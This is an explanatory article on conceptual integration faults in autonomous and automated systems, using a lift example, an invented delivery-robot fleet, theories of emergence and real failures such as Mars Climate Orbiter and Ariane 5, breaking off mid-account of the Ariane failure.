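# Conceptual integration faults in autonomous systems and their relation to emergent behaviour

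## Faults, conceptual models and integration

A conceptual integration fault is a mismatch between the conceptual models that two or more integrated parts of a system rely on, which can make the whole system fail even when each part meets its own specification. A conceptual model is a set of assumptions, built into a part or held by its designer, about what a signal, object or situation is and how it will behave. No standard defines "conceptual integration fault". This working definition is meant to cover problems that engineers know by other names, such as architectural mismatch and inconsistent assumptions.

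The problem can occur in any engineered system, but autonomous systems are especially exposed to it. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, defines an autonomous system as one with AI-based components that let it decide its own course of action, including in situations that nobody programmed or anticipated. Such a system is usually assembled from separate parts. A delivery robot might combine a camera model from one supplier, a route planner from another and a human supervisor who watches a dozen robots on a screen, and each of the three uses some concept of "blocked" or "stopped". If these concepts differ, the robot can fail even though every part works, and engineers may call the failure emergent because it comes from the interaction between the parts rather than from any single part.

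### From fault to failure

Most of the vocabulary comes from research on dependable computing. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a system as anything that interacts with other entities, which may be hardware, software, people or the physical world and which make up its environment. A component is a system inside a larger one. The subdivision stops where further structure is invisible or of no interest, so a human operator is a component just as a program is. A component's service is what it does as its users perceive it, and its service interface is the part of its boundary where they receive that service.

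Three definitions build on this:

- A **failure** is an event: the service that a system delivers departs from correct service.
- An **error** is the part of the system's total state, whether or not users can perceive it, that may lead to a failure.
- A **fault** is the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error.

A fault can lie dormant for years until some input activates it and causes an error. The error may have no effect, because the program may overwrite the wrong value before anything uses it. But if the error reaches the component's interface, the component fails, and its failure is a fault for the larger system and for any other component that relied on its service.

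Ingram, Riddle and colleagues (2014), in *SoS Fault Modelling at the Architectural Level*, worked through this chain for an emergency service in northern Italy, where separately managed ambulance and fire services share one call centre. In one of their cases, an operator hears the address correctly but gives the ambulance crew a wrong one. This is a failure of the call centre and a fault in the service as a whole. The resulting error is that the crew is heading to the wrong place. The operator can still catch the error by checking the recording of the call, or the crew can catch it on arrival. If nobody does, no ambulance reaches the casualty, which is a failure the public can see. If the caller gave the wrong address, Ingram and colleagues count no fault, because they treat the caller as part of the environment and the service behaved as expected given the information it received. What can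 count as a fault therefore depends on where the analyst draws the system's boundary.

A service can fail because it departs from its specification or because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. Avižienis and colleagues call the second cause a specification fault, and list misinterpretations, unwarranted assumptions and inconsistencies among its forms. They add that people may recognise such a failure only afterwards, from its consequences. Conceptual integration faults are an unusual kind of specification fault because the inconsistency lies between two components' specifications, so a reviewer can read each one in full and find nothing wrong.

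An assumption is a condition that a component needs to be true but does not itself bring about. For example, a braking controller assumes that the speed reading is fresh but cannot ensure this. Avižienis and colleagues call this relation trust, which they define as accepted dependence of one system on another. The acceptance may be explicit, even laid down in a contract between the two systems, or implicit and "even unthinking". Unthinking assumptions are harder to deal with because nobody can compare them with those of neighbouring components until somebody has written them down.

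### What a specification has to prove

To say exactly where an assumption enters, it helps to borrow a relation from requirements engineering, the discipline of working out what a system is supposed to achieve. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson developed it in the 1990s; Zave dates the start of the work to a joint paper of 1992 and its mature form to "Four dark corners of requirements engineering" in 1997. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course page, condenses their definitions. A requirement R states what the customer wants to be true in the world. Domain knowledge W describes the world as it would be without the machine, or in spite of it. A specification S states what the machine must do, in terms that a programmer can implement directly. The three have to stand in this relation:

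W, S ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means "entails", so anyone who accepts W and S can deduce R without knowing anything more about the environment. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, writes E instead of W and explains why the relation has to be an entailment. The weaker statement "if W and S hold, then R holds" would be another claim about the world that somebody would have to check.

W is indispensable because a machine can reach only a small part of the world. Jackson's example is a lift. The control program can switch the motor on and off, set its direction and read a sensor at each floor. The customer cares about none of these things, only that the car should rise to a floor and stop there. Some facts about lifts bridge the gap:

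- With the motor on and set upwards, the car starts to rise within 0.2 seconds.
- The car can move only vertically, from one floor to the next.
- A floor's sensor is on while the car is anywhere between 8.25 inches below the floor and 0.25 inches above it.
- When the motor switches off during a climb, the car rises another 8 inches and halts.

The specification is then to set the motor upwards, switch it on, wait for the sensor to come on, and switch the motor off. The sensor comes on when the car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car coasts for 8 inches and stops a quarter of an inch short of level, so R is satisfied. The figure of 8 inches appears nowhere in the program. If it were wrong, the program would still meet its specification, but the car would stop in the wrong place. Jackson attributes a class of failures to this kind of error, in which the hardware performs correctly and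 the software satisfies its specification, but the result may still be disastrous.

### Two teams, two versions of W

To extend Jackson's lift example with an invented case, suppose a second team builds a door controller. Its requirement is that the doors open only when the car is standing at a floor. Its specification is to open them when the floor's sensor comes on, and at no other time. Its domain knowledge is that the sensor is on exactly when the car is standing at the floor. The requirement follows from the specification and the domain knowledge, and the lift team's own proof is unaffected. But when both controllers operate in the same shaft, the doors begin to open while the car still has 8 inches to climb.

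Write A for the lift team and B for the door team. A conceptual integration fault is present when

W_A, S_A ⊢ R_A and W_B, S_B ⊢ R_B,

but W_A and W_B cannot both be true of the system as installed, and the point on which they conflict matters to what the whole must do. The last condition keeps out harmless disagreements, such as two teams with different ideas about the colour of the car. Dstl distinguishes verification, a check against the specification, from validation, a check against what the user needs. Verification succeeds here for both controllers. Only validation of the combined lift has a chance of catching the problem.

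In the earlier chain, the fault is the conflict between W_A and W_B. It is dormant when the car is at rest because the two interpretations of the sensor then agree, so testing the doors on a stationary car would not reveal it. A car approaching a floor activates the fault. The error is the door controller's internal record that the car has arrived, and the failure is the doors opening while the car is still moving. The usual first step, in which one component's failure causes a fault in its neighbour, is missing. The sensor worked as its makers intended, so a monitor that checks for failed components would detect nothing.

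Two contradictory statements cannot both be true, and here the door team's W_B was false. But it would have been true with a sensor that came on only when the car had stopped level with the floor, so the fault was not simply the door team's mistake. Jackson points out that "machine" and "environment" are relative terms, and that for the developers of an operating system's kernel the rest of the same computer is environment. Similarly, much of what one team must take as given about the world consists of design decisions that other teams are free to change. Whether to repair the sensor, the door controller or the document that describes the signal is a matter of judgement, which fits the word "adjudged" in the definition of a fault.

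Formal proof gives limited protection against conflicting premises. If the two teams' premises contradict each other, a reviewer who pools them will be able to prove that the whole lift is safe, because contradictory premises entail every statement, true or false. Somebody has to check first that the premises are consistent. Even that check can miss the conflict if both teams have written "the sensor is on when the car is at the floor" and mean different things by "at". Jackson gives the example of the term "flight" in an airline's software, where it may be unclear whether a cancelled flight is a flight, or whether one flight can have two legs on different aircraft. His remedy is to build descriptions only from basic terms whose instances people can recognise reliably, and to state for each term how to tell an instance from a non-instance.

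### Four faults that resemble it

The same lift can go wrong in other ways that look similar from the passenger's side but call for different detective work.

| Fault | Case in the lift | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual integration fault | The door team reads "sensor on" as "car standing at the floor"; the lift team reads it as "car within 8.25 inches" | A comparison of the two teams' assumptions, or a test of both controllers on a moving car |
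| Defect inside one component | The door program reads the sensor of the floor above, contrary to its own specification | A test of the door controller alone |
| Format error at an interface | The lift controller sends the floor number as text; the door controller accepts only an integer and rejects the message | A check of message types, or the first attempt to connect the two |
| False belief shared by all teams | Both teams think that the car coasts 8 inches; with a worn brake it coasts 14 and stops 5.75 inches too high | Measurement of the real lift |
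| Conflict of goals | On a fire alarm, the lift team wants the car to go straight to the ground floor; the door team wants it to stop and open at the nearest one | A comparison of requirements |

Unit mismatches are a borderline case, but they are conceptual faults because the number means different things to the sender and the receiver. A number sent in centimetres to a receiver that expects inches will pass any format check if it has the right type and arrives in the right field.

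A shared false belief is in one respect worse than a conflict, because comparing the documents will not reveal it. Jackson warns that a new system often changes its own environment, and that traffic patterns and human habits are notoriously hard to predict, so statements about the world that looked sound at design time may prove false in operation. If only one team then corrects its model, the shared false belief becomes a conflict.

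A conflict of goals would remain even if both teams had the same complete and correct facts. Given those facts, the teams would immediately agree on one door-and-sensor reading, but they would keep arguing about the fire alarm until someone with authority over both teams decided the matter. Avižienis and colleagues note that even the standard aims of dependability, such as availability and safety, conflict in this way, and that designers have to trade one against the other.

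The table sorts causes, and a single accident may well have several. Avižienis and colleagues observe that system failures are often found later to come from several coexisting faults.

### From architectural mismatch to AI components

The idea has a fairly long history in software engineering. In the 1990s three researchers at Carnegie Mellon University set out to build design tools from four existing pieces of software. A University of Washington lecture slide, *Another motivation*, lists these as an object-oriented database, a toolkit for graphical interfaces, a mechanism for calling procedures in other programs and an event-based system for linking tools. The parts worked but did not fit together. Lecture notes from the University of Mississippi (2018) describe a system so interdependent that a simple code change could force the team to recompile everything.

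Garlan, Allen and Ockerbloom (1995), in *Architectural mismatch*, attributed the trouble to implicit assumptions in each part about its intended surroundings, which either failed to match the actual environment or conflicted with the assumptions of other parts. Conflicting assumptions are the same problem as the conflict between W_A and W_B, whereas a failure to match the environment is closer to a false belief about the world, so architectural mismatch is a somewhat broader notion. In a conference version from the same year, Garlan and colleagues distinguished mismatch from low-level incompatibilities, such as differences in programming language or database schema, which is roughly the distinction between concept and format drawn above. Their evidence comes from their own experience with one project, so it shows that such mismatches occur and can cause serious problems, but not how common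 they are. Garlan and colleagues returned to the subject in 2009 and found that mismatch remained an important concern, although software had changed dramatically.

Ingram and colleagues extended the concern to systems of systems, in which independently managed systems cooperate. These systems are likely to differ in age and in the assumptions behind them, and an owner may change one without telling the other owners.

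According to Dstl, engineers of traditional systems can trace a high-level intention down to precise low-level requirements, but this tracing is much less precise for AI-based components. A set of labelled pictures, for example, partially expresses the requirement that a classifier should meet. It therefore seems that some of the assumptions built into such a component may exist only in the choice of examples and labels. The door team could have written down W_B if asked, but there may be nobody who knows a learned component's assumptions well enough to write them down.

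Allsopp, Calford and colleagues (2021), in *Assuring the Integration of Autonomy*, found limited guidance on integrating new AI-based components with existing systems or with one another. They therefore compiled a taxonomy of integration faults for AI-based autonomous components, intended to help users find suitable mitigations for each category of fault. They presented it as a working version to be developed further.

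Published guidance on assurance shows the same gap. The University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy maintains a body of knowledge for people who have to argue that an autonomous system is safe. Its entry *3.1 Identifying potential deviation from required behaviour* covers deviations in general and points to standard methods such as HAZOP, a structured review of the ways a design could depart from its intent. A separate entry, *3.1.7 Interaction deviations*, covers deviations that arise from interactions. It gives inconsistent assumptions about different elements of the system as one example of a source, and warns that engineers would not identify such deviations by considering each element in isolation, but its "Practical guidance" section reads "To be determined".

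## How mismatched models produce emergent failures

Suppose a company runs 200 small driverless vehicles that deliver parcels in one city. All figures in this example are invented. The system has two conceptual integration faults. Mismatch A is between two programs inside each vehicle, and mismatch B is between the fleet and the people who supervise it.

### Mismatch A: the distance to an obstacle

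*Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2018) divides an autonomous agent's work into five functions. Perception interprets sensor signals, reflection builds and updates a model of the surroundings, goal management picks goals that suit the situation, planning works out how to reach them, and self-adaptation adjusts the agent's behaviour through learning and reasoning. In the delivery vehicle, different teams wrote the perception program and the planner. Perception reports the distance from the sensor to the nearest obstacle, a sensible choice for a team that supplies the same sensor for vehicles of many shapes. On this vehicle the sensor sits 1.2 m behind the front bumper. The planning team assumed the distance was measured from the bumper, so neither team subtracted the 1.2 m.

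The vehicle travels at 8 m/s, takes 0.5 s to react and then brakes at 4 m/s². To stop, it needs

8 × 0.5 + 8² / (2 × 4) = 4 + 8 = 12.0 m.

The planner adds a margin of 1 m and commands a stop when the reported distance falls to 13.0 m. The bumper is then actually 13.0 − 1.2 = 11.8 m from the obstacle. The vehicle needs 0.2 m more than that to stop, so it hits the obstacle at √(2 × 4 × 0.2), or about 1.3 m/s (walking pace).

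Both programs meet their specifications. Every distance that perception reports matches a tape measurement taken from the sensor. In a simulator that supplies distances from the bumper, the planner always stops 1 m short of the obstacle. Like the lift and door teams, each team could prove its requirement from its own domain knowledge, but the perception team assumes that distance is measured from the sensor, while the planning team assumes that it is measured from the bumper.

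### Mismatch B: a request for help

When a vehicle's software cannot decide how to proceed, it stops the vehicle and sends a request to a remote operator. On ordinary days, each vehicle does this once every 10 hours, and an operator takes 3 minutes to resolve each request. The fleet of 200 vehicles therefore sends 20 requests an hour, which is 60 minutes of work, so an average of one operator is busy at any time. The operations team employs four. If requests arrive independently and call lengths follow the usual exponential distribution, the standard Erlang C queueing formula predicts that only one request in 49 has to wait, and that those waits average one minute.

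Then a power cut knocks out the traffic lights across the city. All 200 vehicles stop and send a request at once. The requests take 600 minutes of work, so four operators need 150 minutes to clear the queue. The average vehicle waits in the road for about 74 minutes before an operator gets to it.

The vehicle team assumed that help would come promptly, so it saw no harm in software that stops and asks for help whenever a junction looks wrong. The operations team assumed that requests would be independent of one another. These assumptions may seem compatible, since independent requests would get prompt help. But in a power cut, each team's design makes the other's assumption false. The rule about dark traffic lights makes the requests arrive together, and a staff of four makes the help slow. The mismatch arises because the vehicle team sees a request as a response to street conditions, which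 a whole city may share, while the operations team sees it as an isolated mishap.

*Understanding Emergent Behaviour within the Economic Infrastructure System-of-Systems* (Carhart, Pregnolato and Rosenberg, 2020), a review for Britain's National Infrastructure Commission, calls this pattern "unwanted synchronisation" and lists it among the common forms of emergent misbehaviour. It occurs when systems that normally act independently become correlated because something influences all of them. In one of the review's cases, fuel ran short at Heathrow airport after the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot. Motorists misunderstood what this meant for them, and large numbers went to buy petrol at the same time, which put the supply for private cars at risk.

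### Three ways to define emergence

Calling the collision or the queue "emergent" could mean several things. According to Carhart and colleagues, the term goes back more than a century to Lewes, who used it for an effect of several combined causes when nobody can trace each cause's contribution in the result. Later definitions mostly describe emergent behaviour as dependent on the parts yet in some way independent of them, but they differ on what that independence is.

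Ronald and Sipper (2001) propose a three-part test for emergence based on surprise. A designer describes the local interactions of the components in one language, an observer who knows the design describes the behaviour of the whole in another, and the observer is surprised because the two descriptions do not seem to fit together. Ronald and Sipper admit that people are easily surprised, so they ask how long the surprise lasts, or how much effort it takes to reconcile the descriptions. Neither mismatch meets this standard well, because the surprise in A ends when somebody measures the vehicle, and in B when somebody multiplies 200 by 3 and divides by 4.

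Stepney, Polack and Turner, in *Engineering Emergence*, reject surprise as a test for emergence because it is too subjective. Their example comes from the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid switch on and off according to a simple rule, and patterns called gliders travel across the grid. If emergence required surprise, a glider would be emergent only the first time someone saw one, and only if they hadn't already heard of it. Likewise, the collision in A would stop being emergent once investigators published their report. Hindsight is a further problem because, as Carhart and colleagues point out, investigators need a simple story that others can learn from, and such a story makes an unexpected event look easy to predict.

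*Increasingly-Autonomous CPS* (Hugues and Cancila, 2022), a paper on autonomous systems that combine computing with physical machinery, cites another definition, by Sifakis and others, under which a system's emergent properties are those missing from the original test specifications. This definition is easy to apply, but it makes emergence depend on how thorough the specifications were. For example, a snapped axle would count as emergent if the specifications had omitted it.

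Stepney and colleagues prefer to define emergence by a kind of novelty that does not depend on an observer's expectations. They describe an emergent system in two languages. L covers the components and their local interactions, and H covers the whole, using concepts that L lacks. "Glider" belongs to H because the rule of the Game of Life covers only stationary cells. They suggest that the strength of emergence could be measured by how far H differs from L.

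Mismatch A scores low here because describing the collision requires almost no vocabulary beyond the planner's own, which already includes obstacles and stopping distances. Mismatch B scores higher because, although a single vehicle can wait, only a fleet and its operators together can have a backlog of 150 minutes.

The word "level" does not fit A well, because neither the perception program nor the planner is above the other. In *Emergence is coupled to scope, not level*, Ryan (2007) argues that explanations in terms of levels cause much of the confusion about emergence, and replaces them with a framework based on the scope of the description. This framework suits A fairly well. The collision does not appear in any description of the perception program alone or the planner alone, however detailed. It appears once the description covers both programs and the position of the sensor.

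**Underivability except by simulation.** The most exact of the definitions comes from the philosopher Mark Bedau. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, considers a system made of small-scale parts whose states change according to some rule, which he calls the microdynamic. A state P of the whole is *weakly emergent* if two conditions hold:

- There is a derivation of P from the microdynamic and the system's external conditions, such as its starting state.
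- Every such derivation is a simulation, meaning that it goes through the changes in the parts step by step.

The Game of Life shows the difference between behaviour that is easy to predict and behaviour that is weakly emergent. A living cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Under these rules, a two-by-two block of living cells never changes. But in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, Bedau describes a five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, that grows and throws off debris very irregularly. It settles down after 1,103 steps, and Bedau argues that the only way to find this out is to run the game. If the rule were instead that every cell comes to life regardless of its neighbours, anyone could immediately state the entire future of any pattern, so nothing about it would be weakly emergent.

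A is clearly not weakly emergent, because one line of algebra predicts the result without simulating any journeys. If the sensor sits a distance d behind the bumper and the planner's margin is m, the vehicle is d − m short of the room it needs to stop, and the impact speed is √(2 × 4 × (d − m)). This holds for every approach speed above that figure, so a vehicle travelling at 5 m/s hits the obstacle at the same speed as one travelling at 8 m/s.

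A failure that depends on the number of vehicles and the timing of their requests is not necessarily weakly emergent. B looks more promising because it depends on both, and would never occur with one vehicle on a test track or with 200 vehicles whose requests were spread over a whole day. But the 150 minutes also came from a one-line formula.

The formula works only because the example leaves out the streets, where stopped vehicles block junctions. A vehicle that an operator has just released may drive 100 metres, meet another stopped vehicle and send a second request. If half of all released vehicles got stuck again every time, the operators would face 200 + 100 + 50 + … = 400 calls and 300 minutes of work each. But the share that gets stuck changes from minute to minute. It depends on where vehicles are standing and the order in which the operators take them, and both depend on which vehicles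 got stuck earlier. So for this fuller version of B, the planners would in practice have to simulate the fleet.

It would be very hard to prove that no short cut exists even in principle. Bedau allows for this by treating weak emergence as a spectrum. A slightly weaker form covers properties that can be derived without simulation in principle but not in practice, and the fuller version of B is emergent in at least this sense.

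### A working definition

Researchers use "weak emergence" in several incompatible ways, so it is risky to use the term without defining it. In *Varieties of Emergence*, David Chalmers applies it to phenomena that are unexpected given the lower-level principles. In *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, Wilson (2024) uses it for one of two forms of metaphysical emergence, the one compatible with everything being physical. The summary by Carhart and colleagues groups it with the simplest cases, which anyone can predict from the parts.

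Strong emergence, in Bedau's sense, would give a whole causal powers that do not reduce to those of its parts. He finds no evidence that it is useful in contemporary science, and explaining the delivery fleet's behaviour does not require it.

For engineering purposes, it is more useful to define emergent behaviour more broadly, as behaviour of the whole that is a property of the components' interaction and not of any single component. Both the collision and the queue meet this definition. It is close to what Bedau calls nominal emergence, which covers any property that a whole can have and its parts cannot. Bedau also notes that "whole" and "part" depend on the context. Here, the vehicle is the whole in A and a part in B.

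A real case of the same kind is the 2019 disruption at Victoria and London Bridge, in which backup systems did not engage. Carhart and colleagues report that every component followed its local rules and intended design, and that one key factor was that the power system had not critically failed. On one reading, the backups and the power supply used different definitions of a power failure.

A broad definition of emergence also covers many ordinary successes, such as a parcel arriving on time, because they too result from interactions. Carhart and colleagues make the same point about heating a home, which needs several utilities to work together, and suggest that calling such an intended and predictable result emergent may only confuse people. Emergent behaviour in this broad sense need not be mysterious or hard to foresee, but tests of single components will not reveal it. If the behaviour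 is also weakly emergent, comparing documents and calculating by hand will probably not reveal all of it either, and somebody will have to run the system or a model of it.

### Is "emergent" only a name for ignorance?

In his slides *Emergent Misbehavior*, John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI, considers failures that nobody predicted from a system's components, interactions or design, and asks whether they are "Emergent or just unexpected?" He answers "probably the latter", but adds that in sufficiently complicated settings it may be useful to treat such failures as different in kind. The cybernetician Ross Ashby, whom Carhart and colleagues quote, had gone further. He held that with complete knowledge of the parts, a prediction of the whole can also be complete, and then no extra property can emerge. On this view, a property seems to emerge only because someone's knowledge is incomplete.

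The objection is a fair criticism of much actual usage. The abstract of Mogul's *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems*, for instance, describes emergent behaviour as unexpected behaviour that is not easily predictable from the components, and what is easy to predict depends on who is predicting. The objection also applies to A, at least as a warning. Anyone with a tape measure and both specifications could have foreseen the collision, and a company that called it emergent to suggest that nobody could have known would be misleading the public.

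Bedau replies that weak emergence depends on which derivations exist, whether or not anyone has found them. If someone discovered a short cut for a system that everyone had thought weakly emergent, the discovery would show that it never was. Even a calculator of unlimited speed would have to go through the 1,103 steps of the R pentomino. Bedau (2008), in *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?*, adds that weak emergence consists in a particular kind of complex structure in the network of small-scale causes, and that this structure exists whether or not anyone is trying to explain it.

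In his traffic example, a transit strike puts so many extra cars on the road that traffic jams and everyone in an office arrives late. A history of each car that blocked another would explain the delays, but it would leave out that everyone would still have been late with different cars on the road, because the strike had pushed traffic density above a critical level. The same is true of the queue in B. Each vehicle's log shows a dark traffic light, a request and a long wait, and 200 such logs would explain every delay. But they would not show that any other 200 vehicles would have waited just as long, which is what the company most needs to know before it spends money on repairing individual vehicles.

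Not all philosophers accept this defence. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports an objection by Wilson and others that Bedau's notion can only be about knowledge, since it is defined by what people cannot derive. The paper then defends the notion by offering a metaphysical interpretation of it. *Setting the Demons Loose* argues that computational irreducibility, which means that no calculation is essentially shorter than the process itself, does not guarantee that a system is unpredictable or emergent.

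The working definition does not depend on the outcome, because it never claims that emergent behaviour is underivable. Even Ashby's complete knowledge would predict the collision only if it included how the parts fit together, in particular the 1.2 m between sensor and bumper. Someone who knew everything about the planner but nothing about the rest of the vehicle could not predict it, nor could someone who knew only about perception. This dependence on how the parts fit together is a fact about the vehicle. Even after everybody has learned of the 1.2 m and the collision no longer surprises anyone, the vehicle will still hit the obstacle until somebody changes the software.

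### Mismatches that cause no visible failure

It would be tidy if conceptual integration faults and emergent failures always came together, but each can occur without the other. A mismatch often does no harm because something else in the system absorbs it. In A that something is the planner's margin, and a modest change in it decides the outcome:

| Margin | Reported distance when the stop begins | True gap | Result at 8 m/s |
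|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 13.5 m | 12.3 m | Stops 0.3 m short |
| 1.0 m | 13.0 m | 11.8 m | Hits at about 1.3 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 12.5 m | 11.3 m | Hits at about 2.4 m/s |

With a margin of 1.5 m, the fault could stay in the fleet for years. The planning team might then reduce the margin to 1 m so that vehicles could pull up closer to customers' doors. The team might test the new planner alone and find that it works perfectly. Carhart and colleagues note more generally that improving one part of a system can create an incompatibility elsewhere that makes the whole system fail.

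Good brakes can also hide the fault. If the planner assumes 4 m/s² but the vehicle achieves 5 m/s² on a dry road, the vehicle needs only 10.4 m to stop and ends up 1.4 m from the obstacle. Trials in a dry summer would not reveal the fault, and the first collision would happen when autumn rain reduced the braking.

Spare operators play the same part in B. Suppose that "prompt" means within 5 minutes. Four operators can start on four requests at once and on four more after 3 minutes, so they can handle eight simultaneous requests promptly. A pilot scheme with eight vehicles could go through a city-wide power cut without a complaint, and the operations team might take this as evidence that its staffing was adequate.

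The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant is an example of a mismatch that stayed hidden while the equipment worked. According to Hugues and Cancila, the control panel showed that a relief valve had been sent the "close" command, not that it had closed. The two meanings of "closed" agreed as long as the valve obeyed its commands. During the accident the valve stuck open, and the operators made wrong decisions because they relied on the panel. Hugues and Cancila call the behaviour emergent because several minor events combined to produce it. But two of those events were ordinary component problems: the stuck valve and another safety valve that had stayed closed after maintenance. The mismatch over "closed" contributed by hiding the stuck valve from the people who might have dealt with it.

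Some mismatches stop the system at once. If the planning team had expected centimetres where perception sends metres, an obstacle 13 m away would register as 13 cm away, well inside the safety margin, and the vehicle would not leave the depot. This failure also arises from the interaction, so it is emergent in the broad sense, but the engineers would find it the first time they tried to drive the vehicle. Mismatches that survive until deployment tend to have effects small or rare enough for some margin to absorb during testing.

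### Emergent failures without a mismatch

The Game of Life shows that emergence does not require mismatched models, since its cells have no models. Emergent failures do not require them either. Suppose two delivery vehicles meet in an alley too narrow for both, and each runs the same software with the rule "wait until the other vehicle has passed". They will wait forever, even though they have the same correct picture of the alley and were programmed by the same people. Carhart and colleagues list this as deadlock, a circular dependency between systems. If the rule were "back out to let the other vehicle through, then try again", the vehicles might instead enter livelock, backing out and returning in step as each reacts to the other, without ever reaching a stable state.

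Resonance can produce a failure in much the same way. Soon after London's Millennium Bridge opened, its movement led pedestrians to walk in step and shift their weight from side to side in similar ways to keep their balance, which made the bridge move more. This feedback between bridge and walkers would have been the same if everyone involved had expected it. Carhart and colleagues describe the movement as "unexpected to some", but a mistaken expectation about pedestrians would be a false belief about the world, not a conflict between the models of two parts.

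Congestion needs no mismatch either, as a change to B shows. Suppose the vehicle and operations teams compare their assumptions and agree that all 200 vehicles will ask for help at once in a power cut. The mismatch is gone, but the next power cut will still produce a 150-minute queue. In A, by contrast, once the two teams agree where the distance starts, subtracting 1.2 m permanently removes the collision. In B, agreement only shows the company what it has to pay for. It would need 100 operators to reach every vehicle within 5 minutes, and 99 of them would have nothing to do on an average day, so it would probably do better to teach the vehicles to cross junctions with dark traffic lights on their own.

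## Six kinds of mismatch, each shown in a real failure

The table lists six kinds of mismatch that have contributed to real failures, each with a question to ask the teams on both sides of an interface. The list is only a starting point, because two parts of a system can be built on different models of almost anything.

| Kind of mismatch | Question for both teams | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Units | What unit is this number in, and who has checked? | Mars Climate Orbiter, 1999 |
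| Operating range of a reused component | What values did the original designers expect, and what values will the new system produce? | Ariane 5 flight 501, 1996 |
| Identity of a named thing | Can one name refer to two things, and how does each part tell them apart? | UK flight planning, 28 August 2023 |
| Category and history of a tracked object | When an object's label changes, does the record of its movement carry over? | Uber test vehicle, Tempe, 2018 |
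| What has happened, and what response is safe | What has to be true for this response to be safe, and which part checks it? | Cruise vehicle, San Francisco, 2 October 2023 |
| One vehicle against a fleet | What happens if every vehicle does this at once? | Waymo vehicles, San Francisco, December 2025 |

These are well-known failures, not a representative sample, so they don't show how common each kind of mismatch is. Only the Ariane and Waymo cases closely fit the working definition, in which each part meets its own specification but the whole system fails. The other four fit it partly, usually because one component also had an ordinary defect. In two of those four, investigators also found a less famous mismatch that fits the definition better.

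The orbiter's navigation software, the Ariane rocket and the flight-planning system were automated rather than autonomous. They followed fixed rules and had no AI-based components. Their failures are still relevant because autonomous vehicles also exchange numbers, reuse old components and refer to places by name. The evidence is also better, because with fixed rules investigators could read the code and documents and establish what each side had assumed. For the three driving cases, much of the public evidence comes from the companies involved or from press summaries.

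### Units: Mars Climate Orbiter

Mars Climate Orbiter reached Mars on 23 September 1999, flew much too low, and either broke up in the atmosphere or carried on into an orbit around the Sun. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) traces the error to a file of numerical data used on the ground.

The spacecraft controlled its orientation with spinning flywheels. Sunlight pressing on the solar array built up momentum in the wheels, and thrusters fired from time to time to remove it. Each firing also pushed the spacecraft slightly off its path. A ground program called Small Forces calculated the impulse (force multiplied by time) of each firing and wrote it to a file. Navigators at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) used the file to work out the spacecraft's trajectory.

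The program wrote the impulse in pound-force seconds, but the navigators read it as newton-seconds. One pound-force is 4.45 newtons, so they modelled each firing as less than a quarter of its real strength. Over nine months these small errors added up. The navigators had planned for a closest approach of 226 km. In the last week their estimate fell to between 150 and 170 km, and an hour before arrival it was as low as 110 km. The spacecraft could survive down to about 80 km. After the loss, a calculation with corrected figures put the closest approach at 57 km.

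The written interface specification required newton-seconds, so the navigators were right to expect them. The Small Forces program did not meet that specification, so the case fits the definition only in part. Testing the program against the specification would have been enough to reveal the error, but the board found no sign that anyone had run an end-to-end test.

A second mismatch on the same mission fits better. The navigators assumed that the orbiter was much like Mars Global Surveyor, an earlier spacecraft with symmetrical solar arrays. The orbiter's array was asymmetrical, so sunlight built up momentum in its wheels much faster. Engineers had planned to cancel this by flipping the spacecraft 180 degrees every day, but they dropped the flips after later studies convinced them that they were unnecessary. They did not tell the navigators. The thrusters fired 10 to 14 times more often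 than the navigators expected, and the units error affected every firing. The people running the spacecraft found frequent firings acceptable, while the navigators reasonably expected few because they thought the orbiter was a copy of its predecessor. The two teams would have noticed the difference if they had compared how many firings they expected each week.

Format errors kept the navigators from using the file for the first four months. Within a week of getting a readable version in April 1999, they could tell that it underestimated the effect of the firings. But they could measure the spacecraft's velocity directly only along the line of sight from Earth, and most of each push was at right angles to that line. The spacecraft was also calculating its own velocity changes, in the correct units, and sending them to Earth, but the navigators did not learn this until long after launch. NASA's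 board thought that comparing those figures with the tracking data early on might have uncovered the problem.

The board called the units error the root cause but also listed eight contributing causes. The navigation team was too small and was supporting three missions at once. It had little training on this spacecraft and raised its concerns by e-mail instead of through the formal system for reporting anomalies. Other statements put even more weight on the process. NASA's *The Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap* (2009), a message to its safety staff, attributes the loss to verification and validation that never confirmed the software met its requirements. An official quoted in SpaceRef's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss* said "the problem here was not the error" but the failure of NASA's systems engineering to detect it. This seems fair, since a project that large will always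 contain some mistakes of this size.

### Operating range: Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. Its inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement, was practically the same as the one on Ariane 4. The inquiry board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traced the failure to a single conversion between two number formats.

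The conversion was in a routine that aligns the unit before launch by finding the direction of gravity and of north. Its results are meaningless after lift-off. On Ariane 4, engineers let it run for about 40 seconds into the flight so that if the countdown stopped in its last few seconds, they could restart it without realigning the unit, which takes 45 minutes or more. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 prepared for launch differently and did not need the feature, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

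While it runs, the routine calculates a quantity called horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity. It converts this from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can be no larger than 32,767. Ariane 4 never came near that limit in its first 40 seconds. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast, and about 30 seconds after lift-off the number no longer fitted. The failure then spread quickly:

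1. The conversion raised a software exception, and the backup unit shut down its processor, as its specification required for any exception.
2. About a twentieth of a second later the active unit, which had identical hardware and software, shut down for the same reason.
3. The active unit put a diagnostic bit pattern on the data line, and the main computer interpreted it as flight data.
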